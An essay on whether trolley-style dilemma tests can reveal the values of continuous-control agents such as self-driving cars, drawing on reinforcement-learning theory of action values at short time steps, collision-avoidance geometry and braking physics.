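# Do one-shot dilemmas misdescribe the values of continuous-control agents?

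## What dilemma tests ask and how a controller decides

A dilemma test is a single question that describes a fixed situation and offers a small set of options with stated outcomes. Researchers infer values from the option chosen. Most such tests are modeled on the trolley problem, posed by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill fewer. Researchers have since put similar questions to the public, to language models and to software meant for cars, to find out what a machine values or to settle what it should value. But cars, drones and robots are continuous-control agents, systems that steer through frequent small adjustments. Each adjustment slightly changes who bears how much risk. Philosophers and engineers disagree about how much anyone can learn about such an agent from an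 answer to a dilemma.

Suppose a car's brakes fail with an elderly man in its lane and a boy in the next one. The car will kill the man if it stays on course and the boy if it swerves. What should it do?

The software that drives such a car makes a different kind of choice on the same street. The car is 30 metres away, travelling at 10 metres a second, and its brakes work. The sensors place the man at the left kerb and the boy at the right one, to within some tens of centimetres, and a prediction module puts the chance that the man steps out at perhaps one in five. The software has to pick an acceleration and a steering angle, each from a range, say twenty times a second. None of these options is labelled "hit the man". In a twentieth of a second the car moves half a metre, and even hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, takes only 0.3 metres a second off its speed. Steering slightly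 left takes the car a little further from the boy and closer to the man. By then everybody has moved, and the software computes again. It will issue about sixty commands before the car has passed, and it would be hard to identify any one of them as the moral decision.

### The Moral Machine and what came after it

The best-known dilemma test is the Moral Machine, an online game that opened in 2016. It showed each player two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves, and asked the player to click on the preferable one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the brakes have failed. Staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the three people in the car, a man, a woman and a boy. Each session had thirteen scenes, nearly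 all drawn from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. Nine factors varied: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

For each factor, the team computed how much a character's chance of survival rises when only that factor changes, averaged over everything else in the scenes. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The age effect was 0.49, which means players spared the younger group about three times in four, since one of the two groups always dies. Countries fell into three clusters, which the team labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference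 for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

Awad and colleagues saw the three strong preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics, but noted that a German ethics commission had rejected any distinction by age in 2017. They acknowledged that the players selected themselves and that the game fixes everyone's identity and fate with complete certainty, which they called technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable. They also mentioned briefly that a car has to divide risk among the people on the road even when harm is only possible, and that such cases are more common than those in which harm is inevitable. That observation could be the basis for a quite different experiment.

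The game measured people's opinions of what a car should do. Researchers have since used it to test machines. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put thousands of these scenarios to 75 configurations of language models and measured how far each one's nine preferences lay from the human averages. The distance shrank slowly as models grew, by about 21% for every tenfold increase in size. Takemoto cites the needs of autonomous systems, including self-driving cars, as motivation, but no model in the study steers anything.

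In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) brought the philosopher's dilemma closer to use in real cars. They trained a module to take over a car when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and then to keep course, swerve left or swerve right. The network also had outputs for braking and accelerating, but the researchers blocked them. They wrote 200 collision scenarios, trained the module on 160 of them using preferences from two human raters, and tested it on the other 40. The module picked the option with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers instead trained it on a directly specified reward, that figure peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the rater-trained module had learned ethics as people live it, including self-sacrifice. Two raters are a weak basis for that conclusion. The rater-trained module also never swerved left,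 although doing so would have minimised casualties in half the scenarios, and this looks at least as much like a training failure as a moral lesson.

### Five features of a trolley problem

The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), in *What does matter*, had objected to trolley problems before cars came into it. Her target was the branch of moral philosophy that had spent forty years refining intuitions about such cases. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, condenses her description into five features:

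1. A single person acts, rather than a company, a government or some other organisation.
2. That person chooses once, and no further choices follow.
3. Very little has to happen between the choice and the harm.
4. Whoever chooses knows beforehand exactly what each option will bring about.
5. Nobody gets to ask what would happen if the same reasoning governed a larger number and variety of cases.

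A car on a street with pedestrians has none of these features. The same software may run in thousands of vehicles, so it resembles an institution more than a driver. It decides repeatedly, and dozens of further commands, along with whatever the pedestrians do, come between a touch of the steering and an injury. The consequences are probabilistic, and the software will repeat each decision wherever similar conditions recur. Fried objected that principles built on trolley cases offer no guidance on useful conduct that puts some not yet identified person at some risk. She thought such conduct accounted for virtually all harm to others outside crime, and driving is a clear example.

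Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that scale matters because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". An answer that seems tolerable in one crash may be monstrous as a rule. If every car swerved away from children and towards the old, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park and would in effect lose access to public places. Jaques uses "policy" in the political sense of a rule that applies across many people and cases, while control engineers use it for a rule that applies across many moments of a single drive. Applying a rule across many cases and applying it over time raise separate problems for the dilemma test, and the problem of time gets much less attention.

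### The street in an engineer's terms

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the car's position, heading and speed, and where the people are and how they are moving. A real car has only an estimate of the state, and Roff (2018) bases a case against trolley problems on this fact in *The folly of trolleys*. An action is what the agent does in one time step, the interval between one action and the next. For a car, an action is some acceleration and some steering. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it observes. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions over a stretch of time.

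A reward function, R, scores each step of that course. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the total reward along a trajectory τ as

G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 1 to t = T − 1,

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action the agent takes there, sₜ₊₁ the state that follows, and T the number of states. Engineers who work on planning and control usually write a cost function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed, and try to keep the total low. The score of a policy is the average of G over the trajectories that the policy would generate. Nothing in the sum marks out one step as the decisive one. A collision enters as one very bad term, and passing a cyclist too closely enters as a run of mildly bad ones.

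An agent's value function is different from its values. The value function gives the total future reward expected from a given state if the agent keeps following its policy. Suppose two cars are 20 metres from a crossing with a child beside it, one travelling at 8 metres a second and the other at 14. Neither has hit anybody, but if the cost function penalises collisions heavily enough, the faster car's state has the lower value because a collision is more likely in the next few seconds. An agent's values are the trade-offs it makes between outcomes that matter, such as one person's risk against another's, or safety against time.

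*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that represents the car by four numbers, two for position and one each for heading and speed, and an action by two, acceleration and the curvature of the path. At each planning instant, the planner receives a rough path from a learned driving model and predictions of where other road users will go. It then works out several plans for the next three seconds, each divided into twelve steps of a quarter of a second. It starts from options such as following the rough path, braking, pressing on or dodging sideways, and adjusts each to lower its cost. It discards any plan with a predicted gap of less than five centimetres to another road user and chooses the remaining plan with the lowest cost. A lower layer of software turns the points along that plan into steering, throttle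 and brake. The procedure starts again with new observations before the car has driven more than the beginning of the plan.

Engineers call this receding-horizon control because the plan always reaches three seconds ahead, so the car never gets to the end of it. Hu and colleagues' planner is still too slow for a real car and has run only in simulation, but the scheme is common. *Muninn* (2026), for instance, describes a small drone that replans ten times a second while receiving a hundred position commands a second.

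A controller can select a different plan and still have the car do practically the same thing, which suggests that selecting the best-scoring plan is unlike answering a dilemma test. When Hu and colleagues gave their solver twice as many iterations to improve its plans, it selected a different one in 52% of 3,275 planning instants, but the first point that the car would drive to moved by a median of 14 millimetres.

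### Three meanings of "the agent's values"

A car's "values" may mean the agent's statements, what its cost function rewards, or the trade-offs in its behaviour. In current systems, these differ.

Some driving models now produce words as well as motion. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and text and outputs movement. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes one part that writes out readable reasoning and another that generates the steering and acceleration for the next time steps. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that existing driving evaluations do not directly test whether such reasoning explains the car's path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*,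 Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) checked whether the two agree in rare scenes such as road closures and accidents. Depending on the model, at least one stated action failed to match the driving in 50 to 97% of scenes. The newer Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of any model they tested, but it carried out everything it had announced in only 14% of scenes. When the stated actions and the driving disagreed, the stated actions were usually the better plan. These statements concern slowing down and steering, and have essentially no moral content. If a model's "I will decelerate" is a poor guide to whether it decelerates, its opinion on whom a car should spare is an even less promising guide to how it drives.

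A planner's cost function can be read directly, but its weights alone do not show how the planner trades one goal against another. The planner of Hu and colleagues adds penalties for straying from the learned path, coming close to other road users or the road's edge, exceeding the learned plan's speed, and jerky control, and it subtracts a reward for progress along the route. The researchers set the weight of each term by hand. The terms run on different scales, as Hu and colleagues point out, and progress was the largest contributor to the total in 94% of the planning instants when the car was moving, even though it has a weight of 1 and near-contact with another road user has a weight of 25.

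Watching a controller drive shows how it balances safety against progress. When the researchers deleted the progress term and left every other weight alone, collisions on 36 test routes fell from 10 to 2, and completed routes fell from 22 to 15. They warn against reading too much into the drop in collisions, since a car that stalls may never reach the hazard. Even so, the balance between safety and arriving had shifted without any change to the safety weights. This balance affects people on the street, and in principle it can be expressed as the time a car gives up for a given reduction in risk. Suppose slowing from 10 to 8 metres a second along 40 metres of parked vans adds one second to the trip and lowers the chance of hitting somebody by one in a million. Whether the car slows there shows whether it gives up a second for that reduction. The word "values" best fits this kind of behaviour,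 whatever the agent says and whatever its designers wrote.

The designers of many current systems wrote no cost function for driving. Learned planners commonly train on records of expert drives, as Hu and colleagues note. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the training objective for the part of Alpamayo that produces motion, which learns to turn random noise into the acceleration and curvature found in the training data. The objective measures closeness to a recorded action and has no term for pedestrians or lost time. The resulting policy still makes trade-offs, but no document lists them. Some are presumably copied from the drivers, and others come from errors in the copying.

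### From an answer to a way of driving

If an agent answers that the car should hit the elderly man and spare the boy, the inference at issue is that it values the boy's life more, and that a car under its control will therefore favour children over the old in its driving over thousands of kilometres.

This is partly right, on the generous assumption that the same reward function produces both the answer and the driving. The answer would then show that R is lower for hitting the boy than for hitting the man, but not by how much. Scores of −100 for the man and −101 for the boy produce the same answer as −100 and −10,000. The two agents would drive differently, though, because driving involves trading off a small chance of hitting the boy against a small chance of hitting the man, and both against time and comfort, and those tradeoffs depend on the sizes of the scores.

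In the notation of Knox and colleagues, a dilemma test is a trajectory with T = 2. It has one state, one action and one outcome, so the sum G has a single term. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that each of their own training scenarios is a single-step decision, and they envision a later system whose ethical decisions unfold over many steps. Inferring the long sum from the single term requires three assumptions. The first is that outcomes are certain, which removes the need for a risk metric, a rule for turning a spread of possible costs into one number. The second is that the starting state is given. The question begins with a car that already cannot stop and leaves out its earlier speed, which the same policy chose. The third is that the act alone settles who lives, which a steering command lasting a twentieth of a second rarely does.

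## What a single control action reveals

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, using the rewards it collects. A standard measure of how much a single action matters, even one as brief as a steering command, is the action-value function, Q(s, a). It is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s for one time step and follows its policy afterwards. The value function, V(s), differs only in assuming that the policy chooses the first action too.

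For a car approaching a crossing, Q(s, brake) and Q(s, coast) score each option in the same situation, much as a dilemma test tries to do, so Q looks like the natural place to read a controller's values. Q-learning relies on this comparison, since the agent learns Q from experience and picks the action with the highest score. However, the method runs into trouble when the agent acts many times a second.

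### Why the scores converge

*Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993; see also Baird, 1994) explains that one wrong action in a long sequence of good ones usually has little effect on the total reward. The Q values of different actions in the same state therefore lie close together, while those of widely separated states can lie far apart. Shorter time steps bring the values of the actions even closer. Any learned estimate of Q contains some error, and once the steps are short enough, that error exceeds the differences between actions.

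Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) proved this formally in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*. Let δt be the length of a time step. In state s, action a changes the state at rate F(s, a) and earns reward at rate r(s, a) per second. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The proof has four steps.

1. During one time step the agent collects r(s, a) δt and arrives in a new state s′, where its policy takes over. So Q(s, a) = r(s, a) δt + γ^δt V(s′).
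2. The action has only δt in which to move the state, so s′ = s + F(s, a) δt, plus an error that shrinks faster than δt.
3. If V is smooth, a small change of state changes V only slightly: V(s′) = V(s) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) δt, again plus a smaller error. Here ∇V(s) is the slope of V in each direction in which the state can move.
4. The discount over one step, γ^δt, is close to 1 + δt ln γ. Substituting all this into the first equation gives

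Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) + ln γ · V(s) ] + smaller terms.

The bracket stays finite as δt shrinks, so Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt), meaning the gap between Q and V is at most a constant times δt. The action appears only inside the bracket and in the smaller terms, so halving the time step roughly halves the difference in Q between any two actions. In the limit, Q equals V for every action and no longer ranks them. Tallec and colleagues proved this for systems without randomness. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (Jia and Zhou, 2022) extended the theory to systems with random disturbances, and *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) treats the result as textbook background.

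### A steering error of a hundredth of a second

Suppose a car's steering is slightly off, and holding the error for one second costs 1 unit of reward compared with steering correctly. Holding it for 0.01 seconds then costs about 0.01. Suppose also that an evaluator, such as a neural network trained to estimate Q, is typically off by 0.05 in either direction. It can easily tell a second of bad steering from a second of good steering, because the gap is twenty times its error. But it cannot reliably rank the same two actions when each lasts 0.01 seconds, because now its error is five times the gap. If its errors on the two actions are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will prefer the right one about 56% of the time. (Only errors that differ between the actions do this damage. A network that overrates both by the same amount still ranks them correctly.)

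Baird worked through a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The state is a single number x, the action u is the speed at which x changes, and reward accrues at −x² − u² per second. One can think of x as a car's distance from the centre of its lane and u as its sideways speed. Without discounting, and for very short time steps, Baird's formulas come close to

V(x) = −x² and Q(x, u) = −x² − δt (x + u)².

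The best action is u = −x, which steers back towards the centre at a speed proportional to the distance from it. The only term in Q that contains u is multiplied by δt. In Baird's plot for a time step of 0.0001, Q looks flat across all actions because the bump at the best one is too small to see.

The same problem shows why the loss from a brief error is only approximately proportional to its length, and why a sustained error can lose much more than its first instant would suggest. A car at the centre of the lane that drifts sideways at u = 1 for 0.01 seconds loses 0.0101. If it drifts for a full second, it loses 2.33, because by then it has also moved off centre and has to come back.

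### Advantage per unit of time

Baird's repair was to subtract V and divide by the time step:

A(s, a) = [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] / δt.

This quantity is the advantage per unit of time. In the steering example it is −0.01 divided by 0.01 for the short error and −1 divided by 1 for the long one, which is −1 per second in both cases. For any given time step, subtracting V(s) and dividing by δt cannot change the order of the actions, because V(s) is the same for all of them and δt is positive. A also has a limit as δt shrinks, which is the bracket in the derivation above. The bracket is the sum of the reward the action earns now, the rate at which it carries the agent into better or worse states, and a discounting term that is the same for every action. Jia and Zhou call this limit the "little q-function", by analogy with a probability density, which is also a rate.

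Tallec and colleagues proved how much of the ranking of actions remains in the limit. If the actions chosen by a rival policy π′ never have a negative advantage relative to the agent's current policy π, then π′ does at least as well as π from every starting state. Conversely, if π′ does strictly better from every state, its action must have a positive advantage in at least one of them. Two actions tie in the limit if the difference in their values shrinks faster than δt, so a few fine distinctions can disappear, but the agent can still use the remaining ranking to improve its policy.

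The proof imagines an agent that follows π′ for a time T and then switches back to π. Extending T by a moment changes the total reward at a rate equal to the discounted advantage at that moment. Adding up all the moments gives

V^π′(s) − V^π(s) = ∫ γ^t A^π(s_t, π′(s_t)) dt,

where s_t is the state at time t on the path that π′ takes. The whole difference between two ways of driving is an accumulation of advantages, and no single instant contributes a finite share of it.

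### What happened at short time steps

Baird tested both methods on the lane-like problem, using 100 simulated learners for most settings. Learning counted as complete when the learners' average error in the steering rule fell below 0.001.

| Time step | Updates needed, Q-learning | Updates needed, advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
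| 0.00001 | 1,032,482 | 216 |

In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994) studied a game in which a missile chases a plane. Advantage updating converged at every time step they tried, but Q-learning failed to converge as the time step became small.

Twenty-five years later, Tallec and colleagues repeated the comparison with deep neural networks. They compared their own version, Deep Advantage Updating, with two standard descendants of Q-learning, DQN for tasks with a few discrete actions and DDPG for tasks with continuous ones. The tasks included swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and making simulated bodies walk or run. They adjusted the discount factor so that shorter time steps would not make the agents give less weight to distant rewards, and averaged results over five runs. As the time step shrank, DDPG got worse on two of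 the running tasks, Ant and Half-Cheetah, and became more erratic on the pendulum. Deep Advantage Updating held up well on the pendulum, Ant and a two-legged walker, but it was also sensitive to the time step on Half-Cheetah. The cart-pole results were too noisy to compare the methods.

When the world is noisy, dividing by δt magnifies the noise along with the signal. Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, proved that if an agent learns advantages from one time step at a time, the variance of its learning signal grows in proportion to 1/δt. If it learns from stretches of fixed duration, the variance stays bounded. In their simulations, DDPG and another standard algorithm, SAC, worked in the usual settings but deteriorated substantially with shorter steps and more noise. Deep Advantage Updating also slowed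 down. Their own algorithm, which learns from several steps together, was the most stable in most of the tasks.

When there is noise, a brief action may also affect risk much more than it affects the average reward. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) shows that one action's effect on the average total reward shrinks in proportion to the time step δt, while its effect on the spread of possible totals can shrink as slowly as the square root of δt. For a step of 0.01 seconds, the square root is 0.1. No single rescaling preserves both effects. In simulated option trading, an algorithm that divided by the square root beat its rivals at all but the two lowest decision rates.

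Robot learning has meanwhile moved towards judging short sequences of actions together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) train an evaluator that scores a short sequence of actions and a policy that carries it out. They aimed for faster learning and more purposeful exploration and do not mention Q's collapse, but their method compares options that last longer. The drawback, according to *Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026), is that a robot reacts less well to surprises mid-sequence, so that paper adds fast feedback to slower planning.

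Engineers also can't avoid this problem simply by having robots decide less often. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) reports that smooth motion on real robots typically needs high action rates, such as 60 a second, even though high rates made two of the tested models harder to train and left their motion jittery. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), a controller decides about 31 times a second. Each decision shapes only a short piece of the path, so a poor one does less damage, but it is harder to tell which decisions led to a good result. At about eight decisions a second, the paper's own method largely kept its performance, while the other methods lost more of theirs.

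### What an observer can infer

A single command, if observed exactly, can still reveal the controller's trade-off. In Baird's problem, suppose the reward rate is −(p x² + q u²), where p is the penalty on being off centre and q is the penalty on moving sideways. With no discounting and very short time steps, the best action is u = −√(p/q) · x. If a car half a metre off centre is moving back at 1 metre a second, then √(p/q) is 2, so p is four times q.

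But that inference holds only if the observer knows the form of the reward function and the exact state, and the controller chooses the optimal action. The last condition is the most likely to fail, because the collapse of Q means that a controller loses almost nothing by choosing a different action for one time step. Sensor noise, a rounding error or a slightly undertrained network could all produce the same command. Over many time steps the losses add up, and a controller that keeps making the same deviation either has a different trade-off or performs poorly.

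Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) state in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* that, for a system acting in discrete steps, a policy's total shortfall from the best possible policy is the expected sum of its losses at each step. If each loss is of order δt and a drive of length T contains T/δt steps, the total is of order T, however short the steps are. In the steering example, sixty consecutive commands of 0.05 seconds lose about 0.05 units each and 3 units in total. Blanchet and colleagues also proved, under fairly strong smoothness conditions, that an agent can learn from this "shrinking action signal" without its guaranteed performance getting worse as the time step shrinks. An earlier guarantee weakened in proportion to the fourth power of the number of steps, so halving the time step made it sixteen times weaker.

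The distance a car keeps from each person over several seconds, across many passes, is therefore better evidence of how it trades one person's risk against another's. Hu and colleagues' planner compares options on roughly this timescale, scoring three-second plans, and people who train a machine by stating preferences can also compare whole stretches of driving.

A dilemma test gets a clear answer by making one act large and irrevocable. In terms of Q, "swerve" is a single time step long enough to cover the whole manoeuvre, up to the impact. With the earlier scores of −100 for the man and −10,000 for the boy, the two options differ by 9,900. An evaluator whose estimates were off by 50 would still choose correctly between them, but it could not reliably choose between two steering commands whose values differ by 0.05. So even an answer that matches the reward function is weak evidence that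 the system can apply that trade-off when choosing individual steering commands.

### Where one time step does matter

The third step of the proof requires V to be smooth, and in some places it is not. Tallec and colleagues give the example of the pendulum. From some states a motor can swing it straight up, but from slightly different states the motor must first swing it back to gather speed. V jumps at the boundary between these states, and a single action there can have an advantage that does not shrink with the time step. They say their analysis holds "almost everywhere", and suspect that similar jumps explain the poor results on Half-Cheetah, where the simulated animal can get stuck running on its head or back.

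Driving has such boundaries too. A car travelling at 10 metres a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 8.33 metres to stop. If somebody steps out 8.4 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, a car that brakes at once stops 7 centimetres short. If it waits for one time step of 0.05 seconds, it travels another half a metre before braking and hits the person at about 2.3 metres a second. With a large fixed penalty for any collision, V drops abruptly between the states from which the car can still stop and those from which a collision is unavoidable. A shorter time step narrows the band of distances in which a single step's delay makes the difference, from 50 centimetres at 0.05 seconds to 10 centimetres at 0.01, but it does not reduce the stakes of a decision within that band. If the person's position is uncertain, the probability of a collision rises steeply instead of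 jumping. The advantage per unit of time is then finite again, but it may be hundreds of times larger than at any other point in the drive.

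## When a controller faces an either-or choice

For most of a drive, a controller can choose something between two options, and no single command matters much. But a car must pass a tree on one side or the other, and once it gets too close to people, it may be unable to avoid hitting someone. Robotics has exact descriptions of both situations, homotopy classes for the first and inevitable collision states for the second. Together, these concepts provide the best argument that dilemmas do occur in continuous motion.

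### Left or right of a tree

Suppose a tree stands in the middle of the road, 30 metres ahead of a car. Two paths from the car to the same point beyond the tree belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend gradually into the other without touching an obstacle. A string laid along the road with its ends fixed can't slide from the left of the trunk to the right without being lifted over the tree. In the same way, a path on the left can't bend into one on the right, so the two sides form separate classes. (Paths that circle the tree form further classes, which a driver can ignore.) Three trees, one behind another, give eight classes, one for each combination of lefts and rights.

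A pedestrian crossing the road also forces an either-or choice, in this case about when to pass. On a plot of the car's position against time, the pedestrian occupies a region covering the stretch of road he crosses and the seconds he spends there. The car's curve must pass above this region if the car goes first, or below it if the car waits. A curve between the two would go through the region, which means the car would hit him.

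An optimiser that plans by repeatedly nudging a path towards lower cost can't move it from one class to another, because the path would have to cross the trunk, where the cost is enormous. Engineers therefore commonly start the optimiser on both sides and compare the finished plans, so the software does make a discrete choice. The planner of Hu and colleagues similarly compares plans from several starting points.

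The car, however, commits to a side much later than the software does. Moving 1.5 metres sideways at a gentle 1 metre per second squared takes 1.7 seconds, or about 17 metres of road at 10 metres per second. For the first 13 metres, the car can drive straight and still be able to pass on either side, however often the planner switches between them. And if both sides are clear, the choice doesn't show whom the car would prefer to put at risk.

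### States with no way out

A dilemma test needs a situation in which every option hurts somebody. The roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined an inevitable collision state as one from which every trajectory the car could follow eventually hits an obstacle. ICS(B) is the set of these states when B is the set of obstacles, including their future movements.

With two people on the road, this definition also identifies the states that a dilemma test describes, which belong to ICS(man and boy) but to neither ICS(man) nor ICS(boy). From these states, the car can avoid either the man or the boy, but not both.

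Such states can arise briefly on an ordinary street. Suppose the man is straight ahead, the boy is 1.5 metres to his right and there is a wall on the left. As before, the car is travelling at 10 metres a second and needs 8.3 metres to stop. Its tyres can change its velocity by at most 6 metres per second squared in any direction. With the best mix of steering and braking, it needs about 6.7 metres to move 1.5 metres sideways. (This treats the car as a point that can redirect its grip instantly, which overstates its ability to swerve.) If the man is more than 8.3 metres away, the car can brake and hit nobody. If he is less than 6.7 metres away, the car hits him whatever it does. Between those distances, it can't stop in time but can still hit the boy instead of the man. This trolley problem exists only in a strip 1.6 metres long, which an unbraked car crosses in 0.16 seconds, or about three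 time steps.

Planners try to avoid such states. One safe trajectory is enough to prove that a state is not an inevitable collision state, so a planner doesn't need to check every possible trajectory, which would be impossible. It can instead test a few emergency manoeuvres, such as full braking with the wheel straight or slightly turned, and accept only plans that always keep at least one of them collision-free. This method is cautious, because it rejects some states from which an untested manoeuvre would have avoided a collision. It also depends on predicting what people will do. If the man steps out unexpectedly, the car can end up in the strip even though every earlier check succeeded.

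### Braking in a straight line

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, accepts that a person may be inside a car's stopping distance but denies that the car then faces a dilemma. Davnall argues that the car should brake as hard as it can in a straight line, because that is always the least risky option.

The argument starts from tyre grip, because a car can change its motion only through its tyres. Braking and steering share a limited amount of grip. If a car swerves while braking at the limit, it exceeds the available grip and skids, and a sliding tyre grips less well than a rolling one. If it brakes less to avoid skidding, any collision happens at a higher speed. A skid can also turn into a spin, which exposes the side of the car, where it protects people badly. Davnall cites figures that put a driver's risk of death at 3% in a frontal impact at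 30 miles an hour and 25% in a side impact.

So the two options are unequal, and only a large difference between the people at risk could justify the swerve. Davnall doubts that a car could detect such a difference. People standing behind other people are hard to count, and a frail person may look much like a sturdy one. Children who have run into the road may also leap back towards the pavement just as the car heads there. A kerb or a patch of loose gravel can destabilise a swerving car that would have stopped safely on its original line.

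The conclusion assumes a single car with sound brakes and ordinary tyres, no other vehicle in its way, and sensors not much better than those of 2019. It also assumes that any steering must be sharp because the obstacle is so close. This last assumption is too strong. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras's rule, and a car that uses a fifth of its grip for steering still has 98% of it for braking. Suppose somebody is 6 metres ahead of the car in the example. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits them at 5.3 metres a second. If it uses a fifth of its grip for steering, its forward speed at that point is 5.4 metres a second, and it has moved 36 centimetres sideways. That could turn a square hit into a glancing one, or into a miss if the person was near the edge of the car's path.

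The same arithmetic supports Davnall's case against swerving at town speeds. With 7.5 metres to go, a car that brakes in a straight line hits the man at 3.2 metres a second, while one that steers away from him hits the boy at about 5.4. A test that stipulates a death either way hides this difference. But at 20 metres a second, with the pair 20 metres ahead, the impact speeds are 12.6 and about 13.5 metres a second. The braking lost by steering then accounts for little of the harm, so the case against swerving has to rest on the risk of skidding and on what the car doesn't know.

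Davnall admits that other vehicles complicate matters. If a truck is coming head-on, braking to a halt does little to protect the people in the car. If a truck is following too closely and a loose tarpaulin blows across the road, an emergency stop may cause more harm than hitting the tarpaulin. Davnall says only that stopping is "at least good enough to be worth considering" in such cases. On a bend, the car may have to steer to stay in its lane, though it should already be going slowly if the bend is tight. Better sensing would weaken the argument further. Davnall grants that maps could one day record kerb heights, and objects on privacy grounds to cars that look up people's records. But a car doesn't need records to count the people in the road, and Davnall's objection to counting is that today's sensors do it badly.

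Regulators have partly adopted the same default. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping permits a car to swerve only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with anybody in the car's predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that braking should remain the default until cars can estimate the risks of swerving much better.

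A braking rule also keeps the dilemma from revealing a controller's values. One controller might prefer to spare the boy and another the man, but if both follow Regulation 157, both will brake towards whoever is in front, because neither may swerve into the other person. An observer would learn that the cars obey the rule, but not whom each controller would rather spare.

### Too slow to need a choice, too fast to make one

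Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that the two conditions for a trolley case may be incompatible. The car must be unable to avoid a collision, yet have enough control to decide who suffers it. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't steer towards a chosen victim either. If they work and a pedestrian steps out in front of a slow car, the car has time to choose, but the stakes are unequal because the pedestrian might die, whereas hitting a wall might only injure the passenger. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car probably has too little control to choose. Himmelreich would rather discuss everyday traffic.

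Himmelreich says only that the two requirements "might" conflict, and does not argue from rarity alone. Rare crashes will still happen over enough driving, and the car needs some response to them.

We can test this idea on the street with the man and the boy. This table gives the distance the car needs to stop, the distance it needs to move 1.5 metres sideways, and the time an unbraked car takes to cover the difference between the two.

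| Speed (metres a second) | To stop | To move aside | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 m | stops first | none |
| 10 | 8.3 m | 6.7 m | 0.16 s |
| 20 | 33.3 m | 14.0 m | 0.97 s |
| 30 | 75.0 m | 21.1 m | 1.8 s |

Himmelreich is right about slow cars. Below about 7.7 metres a second (28 kilometres an hour), a car that has room to steer clear also has room to stop. At 10 metres a second, the either-or state exists but leaves hardly any time to recognise it. The stretch in which a car can steer but not stop gets longer at higher speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed and swerving distance only roughly in proportion to it. The true intervals are presumably shorter, since real cars at the limit of their grip are much harder to control than an idealised point. Still, Himmelreich's conflict is sharpest when a passenger's life is weighed against a pedestrian's,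 because only high speed makes those harms equal, whereas two pedestrians are about equally vulnerable at any speed.

### Why a car can hesitate

Dilemma tests also assume that the agent will choose one of the options, but a physical system can fail to choose. According to *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984), nothing can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input that varies continuously.

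The name comes from a donkey that starves between two bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A_t(x) is the position at time t of a donkey that starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in where the donkey starts makes only a small change in where it is at time t. A_t(x) must therefore take every value between 0 and 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. So for any t, even one long enough for the donkey to starve, there is a range of starting points, possibly tiny, from which it is still between the bales at time t.

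Giving the donkey a rule for breaking ties doesn't help, because it then has to decide whether it faces a tie. Random noise doesn't help either, because it is as likely to push the donkey into indecision as out of it.

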